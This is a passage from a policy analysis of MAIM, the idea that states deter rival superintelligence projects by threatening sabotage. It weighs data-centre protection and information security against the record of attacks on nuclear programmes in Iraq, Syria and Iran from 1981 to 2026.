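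Information security, the protection of a company's models, code and plans, has the clearest benefits. It makes theft harder, keeps malicious code out of training runs and is worth having even if no rival ever attacks. It is a problem for MAIM, because the measures that stop thieves also stop the rival's spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so they cannot want companies to have no security. MAIM would work best if companies could stop criminals but not the American or Chinese intelligence services. Security would be hard to build to that standard on purpose, and other intelligence services could use a gap left for one of them.

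Mazarr's plan has a similar problem. He wants the United States to conceal parts of its own AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other and have more reason to assume the worst. They could partly make up for this by volunteering information, as the United States and the Soviet Union could through the ABM Treaty's commission.

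### If only one side adopts a strategy

If the United States left its data centres exposed while China protected its own, China could threaten American projects without facing an equal threat, and sabotage would do little to hold back a Chinese recursion. Exposure might reassure Beijing, but Washington could not count on restraint in exchange. In the simplest of Root's games, sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Deliberate vulnerability therefore makes sense only as a bargain, as in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and each country needs a way to detect when the other starts protecting its data centres.

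A state can protect its data centres without anyone's agreement, and this is the greatest practical advantage of the RAND approach. If the United States did it alone, fewer attacks would succeed, and its leaders could take more time over an ambiguous warning because they would expect to survive a mistake. China would benefit from that patience too. Protection would cost money and might slow companies down, and Mueller expects them to resist it unless they are convinced of the need.

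But Beijing might feel threatened if the United States shielded the AI project China feared most while Chinese data centres remained open to attack. The danger would be greatest while the defences were being built, because Chinese leaders could conclude that they had to strike before the work was finished. An American promise not to attack would help only if they believed it.

How rivals would react to American protection of data centres depends on what they expect from AI. If they share Mazarr's view that its advantages will accumulate slowly, the protection is a nuisance to them at most, and one-sided resilience is clearly safer than one-sided exposure. If they think recursive self-improvement could bring lasting dominance within months, a protected data centre looks much like the nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty prohibited, because it would let its owner do something others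 might not survive.

A government unsure which view its rival holds could begin with measures that are useful either way. Mueller recommends better tools for tracing covert attacks, which would make retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who had not attacked. The government could also keep spare computing capacity for hospitals, banks and other ordinary users while leaving its largest training sites above ground, where satellites can watch them. But spare capacity can also run AI systems that do research, so the rival would still have to trust the government's account of how it used the chips.

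## Attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, 1981 to 2010

Nobody has yet reported an attack on a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges in Iran around the end of 2009. The questions for each case are what the IAEA knew, who decided to attack, what the attack destroyed, how the Security Council reacted and what the target did next.

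The target's later behaviour is the best test of deterrence. Destroying equipment only delays a programme, unless the attacked government, or another one watching, decides that such a project is no longer worth attempting.

A state can make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon by producing plutonium or by enriching uranium. A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant must separate from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Enriching uranium means raising the share of the rare form that sustains a chain reaction, usually with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. A reactor is one large building that takes years to replace, but centrifuges are small machines that a state can replace in batches and spread across several sites, so an attacker will struggle to get rid of them for good.

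### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought Osirak, a research reactor, from France in 1976 and said it was for science. Israel believed Iraq wanted it to build a bomb. Iran, then at war with Iraq, bombed the site in September 1980 and did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

Menachem Begin's cabinet decided alone to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Israel called the raid self-defence and argued that it had to come before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could cause a meltdown. A government that reasons this way has to decide whether to attack before anyone can have proof of a weapon.

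The IAEA found no violation by Iraq, which had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and had put all its nuclear activities under the agency's safeguards. The agency told the Security Council that these safeguards had so far worked satisfactorily. Israel objected to what Iraq might do with the reactor years later. Inspectors can account for uranium, but they have no procedure for determining whether a state will break its promises in future.

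All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)* twelve days after the raid. The resolution condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel, which had never joined the treaty, to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. It imposed no sanctions, although Iraq's foreign minister had wanted them when he negotiated the text with the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick. Israel paid Iraq nothing and has never opened its reactor at Dimona to inspectors.

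The resolution also called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". The Council therefore objected both to raids like this one and to threats of them, and MAIM is a policy of making such threats.

The Council also thought the attack was a serious threat to the safeguards system. Iraq had accepted inspectors, who had reported nothing wrong, and Israel had bombed the reactor anyway. The raid weakened assurance by giving other governments a reason to doubt that accepting inspections would protect them.

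### Whether the raid slowed Iraq down

The raid's defenders can point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no bomb when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making the job easier.

*Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's history of the Iraqi programme based on several new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that preventive attacks can make the target more dangerous in the long run.

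Other critics doubt that Osirak could have supplied the plutonium for a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making it and depended on fuel from abroad. If Iraq had made plutonium illegally, the fuel supplier would probably have found out and stopped deliveries. If these critics are right, Israel's attack destroyed a fairly harmless reactor and led Iraq to pursue a secret weapons programme.

The dispute depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done without the raid. Iraq may have had no weapons programme in 1981, but a ruler who orders one after a single air strike had presumably considered it before. If he would have sought a bomb eventually, the raid closed one route, though not a very good one, and left him with a slow one. If he would have been content with a research reactor under inspection, the raid created the danger it was meant to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that the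 programme did not yet exist favours the second reading, but it can't settle the matter, because the sources record what Iraq had decided by 1981 and nobody can know what it would have decided by 1985.

Iraq's new programme relied on enriched uranium and stayed hidden. Through the 1980s the IAEA kept inspecting the material that Iraq declared and reported no violation. Inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 war were surprised by how extensive the programme was and how close it had come to a bomb, according to *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative. In 1991 Iraq was found non-compliant, the first such finding on Carlson's list, over work it had hidden from the agency. The inspectors had been satisfied with Iraq's compliance when Israel attacked it.

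*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the journal International Security, warns that a strike may halt a programme temporarily but can drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. This fits Iraq in the 1980s. The 1981 raid delayed Iraq's programme at best, and it seems to have strengthened Saddam's wish for a bomb. The programme ended because he lost the war over Kuwait and had to let inspectors search the country.

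### Al-Kibar, 2007

In 2007 Syria was close to finishing a reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor. Its safeguards agreement required it to declare the reactor to the IAEA, but it had kept the project secret from the agency's inspectors.

American and Israeli intelligence detected the Syrian reactor. By George W. Bush's account, the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the site. Bush preferred to expose it and demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, with the threat of force in the background. This was close to having an international agency enforce limits with a threat behind it, but Olmert, who felt more endangered than Bush, did not trust the plan and found it unacceptable. Israeli jets destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

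His impatience had some basis. Iran's hidden enrichment plant came to light in 2002, but the IAEA's Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. Syria was much closer to its goal. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, called its reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). An inquiry as slow as the one into Iran would have given Syria time to start the reactor, and bombing it then could have spread radioactive material.

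Israel did not admit to the strike until 2018, and Syria insisted that the building had nothing to do with nuclear work. This secrecy probably helped to prevent a war, because Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, was under less pressure to avenge a reactor that he said had never existed. The case shows that even a missile strike can lead to little escalation if the victim has something to hide. The owner of a large commercial data centre could hardly deny that an attack had destroyed something important.

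### What the inspectors could still prove

Israel destroyed the building in Syria, and within seven weeks Syria had removed much of the equipment, demolished what was left and buried it. The IAEA did not receive the allegation that the building had been a reactor until 2008, and had to investigate after the building was gone. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Director General regretted that nobody had passed on the information in time and that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could investigate.

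Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. It told them that the building had been for missiles and that the area lacked the electricity and treated water a reactor would need. After that it refused to discuss the site in substance, claiming that the agency had no authority over it because it was military. The agency replied that safeguards agreements contain no exception for military sites.

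The inspectors therefore had to rely on partial evidence. Satellite images showed that the building matched the size of a North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, the type described in the allegations. Pictures taken shortly after the bombing showed the remains of a large central hall and a cylindrical shield. The pumps on the river could have cooled a reactor of that size. Syria said they supplied a civilian water treatment plant, but it laid the pipe connecting them to that plant only after the attack.

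Samples from the Syrian site contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged this improbable from the particles' shape and distribution. It could not determine their source. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The agency does not claim absolute proof in any case, but here it had less evidence than usual because the attack and Syria's clean-up had destroyed most of what it would have examined.

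On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* reports that 17 of the Board's 35 members voted in favour and 6 against, with 11 abstaining and one absent. China and Russia voted against.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that Russia explained its vote by saying the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". This argument was convenient for an ally of Syria, but it is a serious one, because the Council's powers under Chapter VII depend on a threat to the peace, and Israel had removed the most obvious threat four years earlier. An IAEA official briefed the Council behind closed doors on 14 July. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the members were divided and took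 no immediate action, and no sanctions followed.

The Security Council might have done more if the agency had found the reactor standing. A finding backed by photographs of an unfinished reactor would have been much harder to dismiss than one that rested on water pipes and dust. China and Russia had also both voted for sanctions on Iran in December 2006, less than a year before the strike. But Syria might have shut the inspectors out and started the reactor while diplomats argued.

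### What Syria kept

Syria did not rebuild the reactor, but it kept the fuel. After rebels overthrew Assad in late 2024, the new government promised to cooperate with the IAEA, and in June 2025 it gave the agency unrestricted access to the suspected sites (Arms Control Association, 2025). Samples from one site contained uranium particles, some consistent with an early stage of fuel production. The agency later concluded that Syria had linked another site to planned reprocessing (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

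In July 2026 Syria told the agency about a store it had never declared. Inspectors eventually counted about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026), a Middle East news site. A reactor of the Yongbyon type takes roughly 50 tonnes for a full load, so the Israeli strike left Syria with enough fuel to start a reactor but no reactor to use it in. Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb until a reactor or an enrichment plant has processed it, so the reactor was the right target. Still, the material went uninspected for almost nineteen years.

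Grossi said that the intentions of the Assad government "cannot be judged", although he also called the reactor a very serious proliferation concern. He did not rule out that Syria had set off explosions at the site to obstruct an investigation.

The threat of force also contributed to the disclosure. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Israel had explicitly warned that it would bomb the store if Syria left it unsecured. This is the clearest example in the three cases of a specific threat that led to inspections. It worked on a new government that had no attachment to the material and less to lose than Assad by admitting to it, and the United States was mediating at the time. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute says that the new leaders were eager to settle inherited problems that could damage their efforts to restore the country's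 standing.

The 2011 finding of non-compliance also helped here. It had brought no penalty from the Security Council, but it still stood when a new Syrian government wanted it lifted. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that on 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Israel's bombing had solved the urgent problem in one night, but only the agency could give Syria a way to close the case, which took fifteen years and a change of regime.

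### Stuxnet, about 2007 to 2010

While Iran enriched uranium at Natanz, IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges and published totals every few months. The agency's Board had found Iran in non-compliance, and the Security Council had ordered it to stop enriching and imposed sanctions when it refused. Stuxnet therefore supplemented measures that the agency and the Council had already taken, whereas Israel bombed Osirak and al-Kibar before either body had taken such steps.

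Nobody has officially admitted making Stuxnet. Press reports since 2012 have attributed it to a joint American and Israeli operation that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. If the reports are right, the two governments decided on the attack in secret while the UN Security Council, of which the United States is a permanent member, was asking other states to apply its sanctions against Iran.

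The inspectors saw the damage but did not know the cause. According to the Christian Science Monitor, their count of installed centrifuges rose steadily to a peak of 8,692 in November 2009, and by February 2010 the agency's reports showed problems. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated from these reports that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines within a few months. They work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies nuclear programmes.

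Their estimate is an inference. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke down anyway, but the number that failed in such a short time pointed to sabotage. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who had good reason to play down the damage, admitted only that saboteurs had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges* reports.

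A thousand machines were about 11.5% of those installed. If all of them had been equally productive, and the losses had lasted six months, the plant would have lost about three weeks of output. The true figure may be higher, because many of the installed machines were not yet enriching uranium and the worm may have hit the working ones hardest. Even a loss three or four times as large would be modest. In November 2010 the agency reported that all enrichment at Natanz had stopped. The halt was brief, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, thought the worm might have caused it.

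In a later analysis, the same institute called the worm's effect significant but acknowledged that Iran had kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium, Dawn reported in February 2011. According to CBS News, the institute believed Iran could replace the broken machines this time but probably had limited supplies of the special metals needed to make them. Albright also thought the worm had hurt Iranian confidence, because its designers clearly knew the plant in detail.

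The worm contained information about Natanz far beyond what the IAEA knew, according to a judgement by the institute quoted in the Iran Times, an American weekly for Iranian readers. As with al-Kibar, intelligence services had better information than the agency and used it for an attack. In this case the agency's published counts also gave outsiders, and presumably the attackers, a way to measure the results. In 2012 the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said publicly that saboteurs might have infiltrated the IAEA. He offered no proof, but inspectors whose reports help to assess an attack will have trouble convincing the victim that they are neutral.

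### The discovery of the worm

The operation stayed secret until June 2010, when a security company in Belarus found the worm on computers unrelated to Natanz. By that autumn it had infected about 100,000 machines, mostly in Iran but also in countries such as Indonesia and India. It caused little known damage outside its target, but anyone could now study its code.

Stuxnet is the precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite for covert sabotage, and it worked largely as they would expect. Iran did not respond to it as an act of war, and seems to have spent months replacing centrifuges without knowing why they were failing. But until the worm was discovered, it could delay Iran but not deter it. Iran was warned only by accident, when the worm spread, and was not told what it would have to stop doing to avoid another attack.

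In February 2010, while the plant was still having problems, Iran began to enrich some uranium to nearly 20%, a much higher level than before. By the end of 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice the earlier peak. Iran also seems to have learned to retaliate with cyberattacks. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians with attacks that had disrupted the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013. It is uncertain whether Iran meant these as revenge for Stuxnet or for sanctions.

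The Security Council never dealt with the sabotage. In the month the worm was discovered, it imposed further sanctions on Iran, with China and Russia voting in favour. Iran accepted limits in 2015, in a deal that cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,000 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Sabotage may have helped by giving the negotiators time, though the losses at Natanz look too small to have helped much. The sabotage did not end Iran's interest in enrichment. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb, according to the UN nuclear agency's calculation, reported in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

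### Whether the attacks deterred anyone

After the Osirak raid, Begin announced that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. This policy, which became known as the Begin Doctrine, is the closest precedent in nuclear history for the threat behind MAIM. The threat was unusually credible because the red line was fairly clear and Israel had just shown that it was able and willing to enforce it.

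Starting around 2001, Syria built a reactor despite the threat of attack. The IAEA's analysis of a photograph later indicated that Syria had disguised the building with extra walls and roof sections. Iraq had already turned to a hidden enrichment programme, and Iran put the main centrifuge halls at Natanz underground. These governments took the threat seriously and changed how they pursued the technology.

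Syria's behaviour after 2007 is the best evidence for deterrence in the three cases, because the country apparently never tried to build another reactor. But it had other reasons not to. North Korea's help had become public knowledge, and from 2011 Syria was fighting a civil war in which the government lost control of much of Deir al-Zor. It is unclear whether Assad hid the fuel rods because he hoped to use them one day or because declaring them would have meant admitting to the reactor.

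The evidence is also skewed against deterrence, because a government that considered a weapons programme and dropped the idea for fear of an Israeli attack would have left little trace. Iraq, Syria and Iran are known cases because they went ahead, so they can show that a credible threat sometimes fails but not how often.

A large data centre would be harder to hide today than Syria's reactor was. Iraq's experience suggests that a state under threat of sabotage could instead change its method. After Iraq lost its reactor, it switched to a slower method that its enemies could not see. A government developing AI could similarly move to scattered sites or use fewer chips, which Barnett and Scher think could end the present exposure of AI projects. Sabotage of the largest data centres would give a determined government a reason to start doing so.

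## Iran in 2025 and 2026: an agency finding, air strikes and lost inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. No other case comes as close to having an agency and a hostile state enforce the same limit at once. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to this case.

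### The finding of June 2025

The finding was mostly about old work. Inspectors had spent years asking why there were traces of uranium at places in Iran that the government had never declared as nuclear sites. At the end of May 2025 the agency concluded that three of these places had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from it at a fourth site until 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

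In a written reply that the agency circulated, Iran suggested that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. It also said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't prohibit enriching uranium to 60%, and that inspectors were fully monitoring its 60% stock. The monitoring claim was broadly true, but Iran had cut off the agency's monitoring of its centrifuge production by 2022. Inspectors therefore knew how much enriched uranium Iran had, but not how many spare centrifuges it might have.

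The Board adopted its resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) names China, Russia and Burkina Faso as the three opponents and calls the vote a warning before a possible referral to the UN. A year later, the IAEA's Board (2026) restated its finding that Iran had failed since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities. In its original resolution, the Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council, which would have taken another vote, or claim that Iran was building a bomb. A few days after the strikes began, Director General Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

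On the day of the vote Iran also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

### The strikes and the end of inspections

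Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and on 22 June the United States struck three facilities, including the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The agency halted its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. This account comes from the agency's report of November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian.

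On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Under the law, as the IAEA (2025) summarised it, cooperation could resume only once Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's government complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the Board that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, but Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers themselves.

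Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it still owed the agency access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, tried to restore that access by signing an agreement in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for reporting on and inspecting all of Iran's declared sites and material, including the bombed ones. Araghchi warned at the time that Iran would treat the agreement as void if the old UN sanctions came back. Three European governments had already begun to restore them.

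### How snapback gets round the veto

The sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010 ended under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the Council endorsed in Resolution 2231. The United States wanted a way to bring them back if Iran cheated, but any new sanctions resolution would face a Russian or Chinese veto. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to reimpose them.

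Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another participant had significantly failed to keep its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return. Because keeping the relief required a new resolution, no permanent member could preserve it with a veto. Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

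Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025, before the procedure was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a draft to continue sanctions relief won only four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

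Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, notably by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. They also blamed the United States, which had left in 2018, before Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October, which ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

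The complaint about European conduct has some force, but Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant, not that the participant has kept every promise. When the Trump administration tried to use the same procedure in 2020, after leaving the deal, nearly all of the Council refused to recognise its right to do so. In 2025 most of the Council accepted that the Europeans had that right.

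Snapback therefore restored the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but it couldn't make the two countries apply sanctions that they considered void. China's refusal matters a good deal because it is Iran's largest trading partner. The dispute also spread to the inspections in November 2025, when the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report on how Iran was carrying out the restored Council resolutions as well as its safeguards agreement. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the Board's resolution prompted Iran to formally cancel the Cairo agreement. Measures meant to force Iran to readmit inspectors thus helped end the only agreed plan for their return.

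### From the collapse of the Cairo agreement to the war of 2026

Inspectors kept some access for a while. According to an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), by late February they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction. The bombed sites stayed closed to them. In January the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. Iran answered that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

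Grossi joined American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. On 27 February the agency sent its members a report describing regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and hit military bases, missile launch sites and air defences, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency stopped its inspections again. Satellite images showed that later strikes had hit several nuclear sites, including a heavy-water plant that was badly damaged on 29 March.

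A ceasefire followed in April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on ending the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Dilution means mixing the uranium with less enriched material, so Iran would have to enrich it again to use it in a weapon. The agency was to supervise the dilution on site. A week after the signing, Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

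Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July over a shipping dispute in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The United States and Iran had found some common ground on issues including uranium and inspections, but neither would settle those two separately from the war.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, its first referral of Iran in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any pressure at the Council.

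In December the two sides were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran insisted that it would keep the strait closed until Washington met its seven conditions. Trump told reporters at the start of the month that he no longer needed an agreement. On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, he said that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

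### What inspectors can reach

Between September and November 2026, inspectors reached only Bushehr, a power station on the Gulf coast that neither attacker had damaged, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5% and is the least worrying part of Iran's programme. The agency asked several times to visit a research reactor and a laboratory complex in Tehran, but Iran did not let it in.

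The main concern is Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it before the June 2025 strikes. The agency estimates that this would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's inspectors should check such material every month, but they had not seen it for almost eighteen months when the Board met in November 2026.

Some indirect evidence suggests that at least part of the stock survived. The agency confirmed in February 2026 that Iran had kept uranium of this grade in the Isfahan tunnels, which seem to have escaped destruction, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters dispatch. The agency and the Western powers believed that most of the stock was intact. The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) reported that, according to diplomats, bombs had hit the tunnel entrance but damage at the site looked limited. According to the Straits Times' *IAEA board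 passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, enough for almost five bombs by the agency's yardstick.

None of this replaces counting the material. The agency depends on what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage which shows that the material it sees now is the material it counted before. If Iran readmitted inspectors, showed them 380 kilograms and said that the bombing had buried or scattered the rest, the agency would have great difficulty proving that Iran had hidden the missing 61 kilograms, which would be more than enough for one weapon. Before the strikes, a gap of that size would have been strong evidence of diversion.

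### How much the strikes destroyed

American officials at first disagreed about how much damage the strikes had done and how long they would delay Iran's nuclear programme. Trump announced on 22 June 2025 that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Two days later, American news organisations reported that a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the delay at only a few months. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at many years, while Grossi thought the damage was severe but not total and said that Iran could be enriching again within months.

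The longest estimates came mostly from people speaking for the governments that had ordered the attack. But the Defense Intelligence Agency made its preliminary assessment within days, with little evidence from the ground. The estimates also differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding the plants could take quite a long time, but Iran might be able to make a first bomb much sooner if it still has the 60% uranium and a small number of working centrifuges.

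Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. By the standard formula, enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. The strikes destroyed the large, fixed equipment that had produced the stock, but seem to have left much of the stock itself, which workers can move by truck.

For the plants, the longer estimates have held up better so far. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities the two countries bombed. The strikes may have deterred Iran, or it may be waiting for the war to end or working somewhere else. The agency cannot say which, and it cannot confirm that all enrichment has stopped.

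### What force achieved and what it cost

The case for force is that the agency's procedure had achieved little. Inspectors questioned Iran for years about the undeclared sites, while Iran kept enriching uranium to 60%, a level no ordinary power station needs. When the Board finally found non-compliance, the finding carried no penalty, and the Council was unlikely to add one. Within twelve days Israel and the United States wrecked or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. If the aim was to stop Iran from producing more highly enriched uranium, the bombing probably did far more than another resolution would have.

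But the agency had known where the uranium was until the attack. The bombing ended the monthly checks, and JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* reports that by June 2026 the agency described itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". Any later agreement has to start from the last reliable count, from June 2025. The dilution plan in the June 2026 memorandum would have run into this problem almost at once, because the agency can't confirm that Iran has diluted all its uranium without knowing how much it has.

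The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November 2026 that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning and that Iran was "stonewalling". In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect. The Western governments are right that Iran has a legal duty to let inspectors in and chooses not to. But inspections stopped because of the attacks, and Iran has a reason beyond bargaining to refuse them. To let the agency verify its uranium, Iran would have to tell it where the uranium is, and the attackers are members of the agency. One of them has been threatening further strikes.

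Iran made this concern fairly explicit in November. It cited Trump's public threats, asked the agency to keep its information confidential, and complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. In Syria, the threat of an Israeli strike helped bring inspectors in because the new government wanted to get rid of the old regime's uranium. Iran's government still wants to keep its programme, or at least get something in return for giving it up, and it has kept inspectors out under the same kind of threat.

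### Whether the finding was a licence to strike

Iran also accuses the agency's Western members of using findings to prepare the ground for attacks. Its envoy pointed out in a note before the September 2026 vote that the June 2025 attack came hours after the Board's resolution, and called this proof of a "hidden agenda", as quoted in Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The war of 2026 began a day after a critical agency report. Five days before the Board voted to refer Iran to the Council, Trump said the United States might soon hit Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz.

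The dates do not show that the agency's documents caused the attacks. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations for the June 2025 operation in November 2024, more than six months before the finding. The finding may have affected the choice of day, and it made the attack easier to defend in public, but neither it nor the Council authorised force. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain work that had mostly ended twenty years earlier, which was not a reason to bomb a uranium plant the next morning.

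The Council's reaction was also much weaker than in 1981, when all fifteen members condemned the raid on Osirak. This time one of the attackers was a permanent member, and the Council adopted no resolution condemning the June strikes. The United States and China could each use their veto to block sanctions on their own AI projects, and also to block a resolution condemning them for bombing the other's.

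Much of the harm to the agency comes from the suspicion itself. A government under investigation has now twice seen an attack come a day after an IAEA document, and it may well conclude that cooperating with inspectors helps its enemies. Board members who are unsure whether a breach is serious enough for a finding also have a new reason to hesitate, since air strikes that they do not support might follow their vote.

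### What carries over to AI

Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and the United States has thousands, but Iran had no means of disabling either country's nuclear programme. It fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar in 2025, and in 2026 it attacked shipping, neighbouring states and some data centres. MAIM depends on each side fearing for its own projects. Only one side had reason to in this case, so it provides little evidence about whether mutual fear would work.

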